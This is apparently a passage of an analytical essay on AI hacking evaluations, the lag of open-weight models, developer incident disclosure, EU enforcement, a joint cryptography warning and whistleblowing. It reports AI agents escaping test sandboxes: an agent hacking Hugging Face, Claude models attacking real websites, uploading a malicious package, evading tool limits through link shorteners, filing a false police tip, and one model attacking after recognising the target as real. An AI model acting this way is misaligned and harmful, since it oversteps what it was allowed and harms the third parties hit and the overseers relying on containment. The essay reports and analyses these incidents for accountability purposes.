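The average of 17 steps makes Kimi K3 look less dangerous than the single complete attack does. An attacker needs to succeed only once. If attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are also cheap, since AISI estimates that a full run on the network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

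However, one success in ten is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, the first few failed attempts might alert somebody.

### What outsiders can test, and when

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on its own servers from 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on the Chrome tasks.

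Testers who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer never sees the questions, and train away its refusals to find out what it would do for a determined criminal. They can also repeat a test as often as their budget allows. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the abilities of the models it tested, because it did not try to get the most out of them.

But thorough testing becomes possible only when the weights are public, and by then nobody can recall them. A hospital's security staff could learn from AISI's results for GLM-5.2 what to prepare for, but it was too late to put a filter on the copies people had already downloaded.

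Closed models are harder to test without the developer's help. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the institutes ran the American models with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do, so even the baseline depended on developers' cooperation. Outsiders cannot download or query a model that a company uses only internally, so they could not have tested Anthropic's Model 2 unless Anthropic had given them access.

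The published results are also much fuller for hacking than for biology. A hacking task has a clear result, because the exploit either works or doesn't. AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests.

### How much warning a leading developer's report gives

A report from a leading developer can warn people about models it does not cover. If Anthropic or OpenAI reports that a new model can break into company networks, other developers, including those that publish no reports, will probably build one that can do the same.

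In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for the previous generation, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 January and publishes a full report the same day. If anyone can download an equivalent without safeguards six and a half months later, defenders have until mid-July to prepare. If the report comes six weeks late, as xAI's did for Grok 4, they have about five months. If the developer warns them two months before release, they have eight and a half.

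This is enough time to install a software update, but often too little to replace old equipment in a hospital or power station. The report also has to be specific, because a bank can do more if it learns that a model exploits flaws in a particular kind of software than if it learns only that the model's cyber risk is "high".

Epoch AI's estimate describes past gaps, and the next one could be shorter or longer. AISI makes the same point about the unusually large jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. A lag of six to seven months would have put an open-weight equivalent in October or November. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after Epoch AI published its estimate. Moonshot reported a hacking score far above the previous model's, which suggests a large jump at about the predicted time, although that score can't be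 compared directly with AISI's.

The estimate also covers only released models. A government or criminal group that steals a leading developer's weights has no lag, and a company that builds an equally strong model and keeps it private could use it before any report appears.

### Anthropic and OpenAI report their own accidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

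The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. After a much wider search, Anthropic had counted four incidents in total, all in tests built by the same outside partner.

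The confusion about the internet does not fully excuse the models. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that it was more likely to do real harm and still attacked. We know this because Anthropic published the transcript. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also temporarily stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests.

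On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases in which Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged the harm minimal, but this is hard for anyone else to check because it left out the organisations' names, partly at their request.

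The Philadelphia police spoke publicly about their own case. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a police website for tips about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to an investigator.

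The police complained that Anthropic had taken months to tell them about a bogus tip submitted by one of its AI models (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, October 2026). Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing Claude's training (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*; Fortune).

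### The European Commission's response

Both companies had voluntarily given the European Commission documents about the July incidents. The Commission's AI Office thought the documents were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a spokesperson would say only that the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies. Among other things, the Commission wants to know whether the agents hacked any organisation based in the EU.

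The AI Act may not cover these accidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents got loose during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the lawyers who dispute this are right, a developer can be fined for a weakness in a product it sells but not for an accident while testing it.

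The episode can look like accountability working as intended. Without Anthropic's report, the Philadelphia police would probably never have learned where the tip came from. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. When the AI Office found the voluntary documents inadequate, it had the power to demand more. Anthropic had changed its testing before anyone fined it.

But the two companies facing investigation are the two that disclosed. A competitor that hid the same accident would not have been questioned about it. Suppose a reported accident costs a developer €20 million in fines and lost business, while a hidden one costs €200 million if it comes out. Hiding it is then cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure is above 10%. Hugging Face could examine its own systems and had good reason to complain, so OpenAI could hardly count on secrecy. The police tip was sitting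 in a spam folder, so the chance of exposure was close to zero. Developers therefore have less reason to report an accident when outsiders are unlikely to notice it.

Two facts weaken this objection. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which suggests that the AI Office was also questioning companies that had not disclosed an incident. And any fine would be for failing to contain an agent or assess the risk, which gives every developer a reason to secure its tests.

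A fine could still discourage a company from searching its old transcripts, because it might find something it would have to admit. Disclosure theory predicts this for firms that must reveal whatever they learn. The Commission could counter this by imposing smaller fines for accidents that companies report promptly, and by inspecting the test records of developers that have reported nothing.

These cases can't show how developers will react to the threat of a fine. OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's first both came before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Anthropic kept reporting in September and October, but no developer has yet paid a penalty after disclosing an accident. Even a clear fall in reports after a fine would be ambiguous, because developers might be having fewer accidents, looking for them less carefully or hiding more of them. An inspector could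 distinguish between these explanations by checking a random sample of transcripts from every large developer.

### A warning about cryptography

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

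The public had some confirmation from outside the companies. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat. The article also reports that on 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. Ordinary readers still cannot check the mathematics, but they no longer have to rely only on two companies that benefit from looking powerful.

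Withholding the methods protects people because attackers can now turn a technical hint into an attack very quickly. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

Secrecy also limits defenders, because a company that doesn't know which algorithm is weak cannot replace that one first. It can still list everything in its systems that uses the older cryptography, ask its suppliers when they will switch, and begin its own switch with data that must stay secret for many years. This last step is urgent if the weakness affects encryption, because an attacker can copy encrypted messages today and read them later.

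Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027. If open-weight models need six to seven months to match the unreleased ones, somebody could repeat the discovery with a downloaded model in June or July. Companies that switch more slowly would have almost no margin. The lag could well be longer, since Epoch AI measured hacking skill rather than mathematical skill and compared models that were already public. It could also be shorter, because everyone now knows there is something to find.

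Ding's model predicts that leading laboratories will hesitate to publish such a warning for fear of speeding up their rivals. In this case the two leading laboratories had made a similar discovery and announced it together, so neither gave the other much of an advantage. They also used a confidential channel, which Ding found can make a race less likely.

Announcing that a model found a flaw in the internet's cryptography shows off the model, so a company has more to gain from it than from admitting that its agent broke into a website. Such an announcement is therefore weak evidence that the same company would be as quick to disclose a danger that embarrassed it.

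### When employees speak instead

Some incidents cannot be found by testing a developer's models and come out only because an employee talks. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told the staff and the board that April, but did not tell the public or the FBI because they reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, relying partly on two people who spoke anonymously.

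Speaking up can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner, who called the decision politically motivated. The company denied that the security concerns were the reason. The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's employment agreements, which they said illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators.

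Safety staff in California now have some protection under SB 53, and the European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

Even a small chance that any one employee will talk can deter a company from hiding an accident. Suppose 200 people know about an accident and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 18%, enough to make hiding the accident more expensive than reporting it in the example with fines of €20 million and €200 million. If only 50 people know, the chance falls to about 5%, and hiding the accident is cheaper. A company that wants to keep an accident quiet therefore has a reason to tell as few employees as possible, even among the safety staff whom the law protects.
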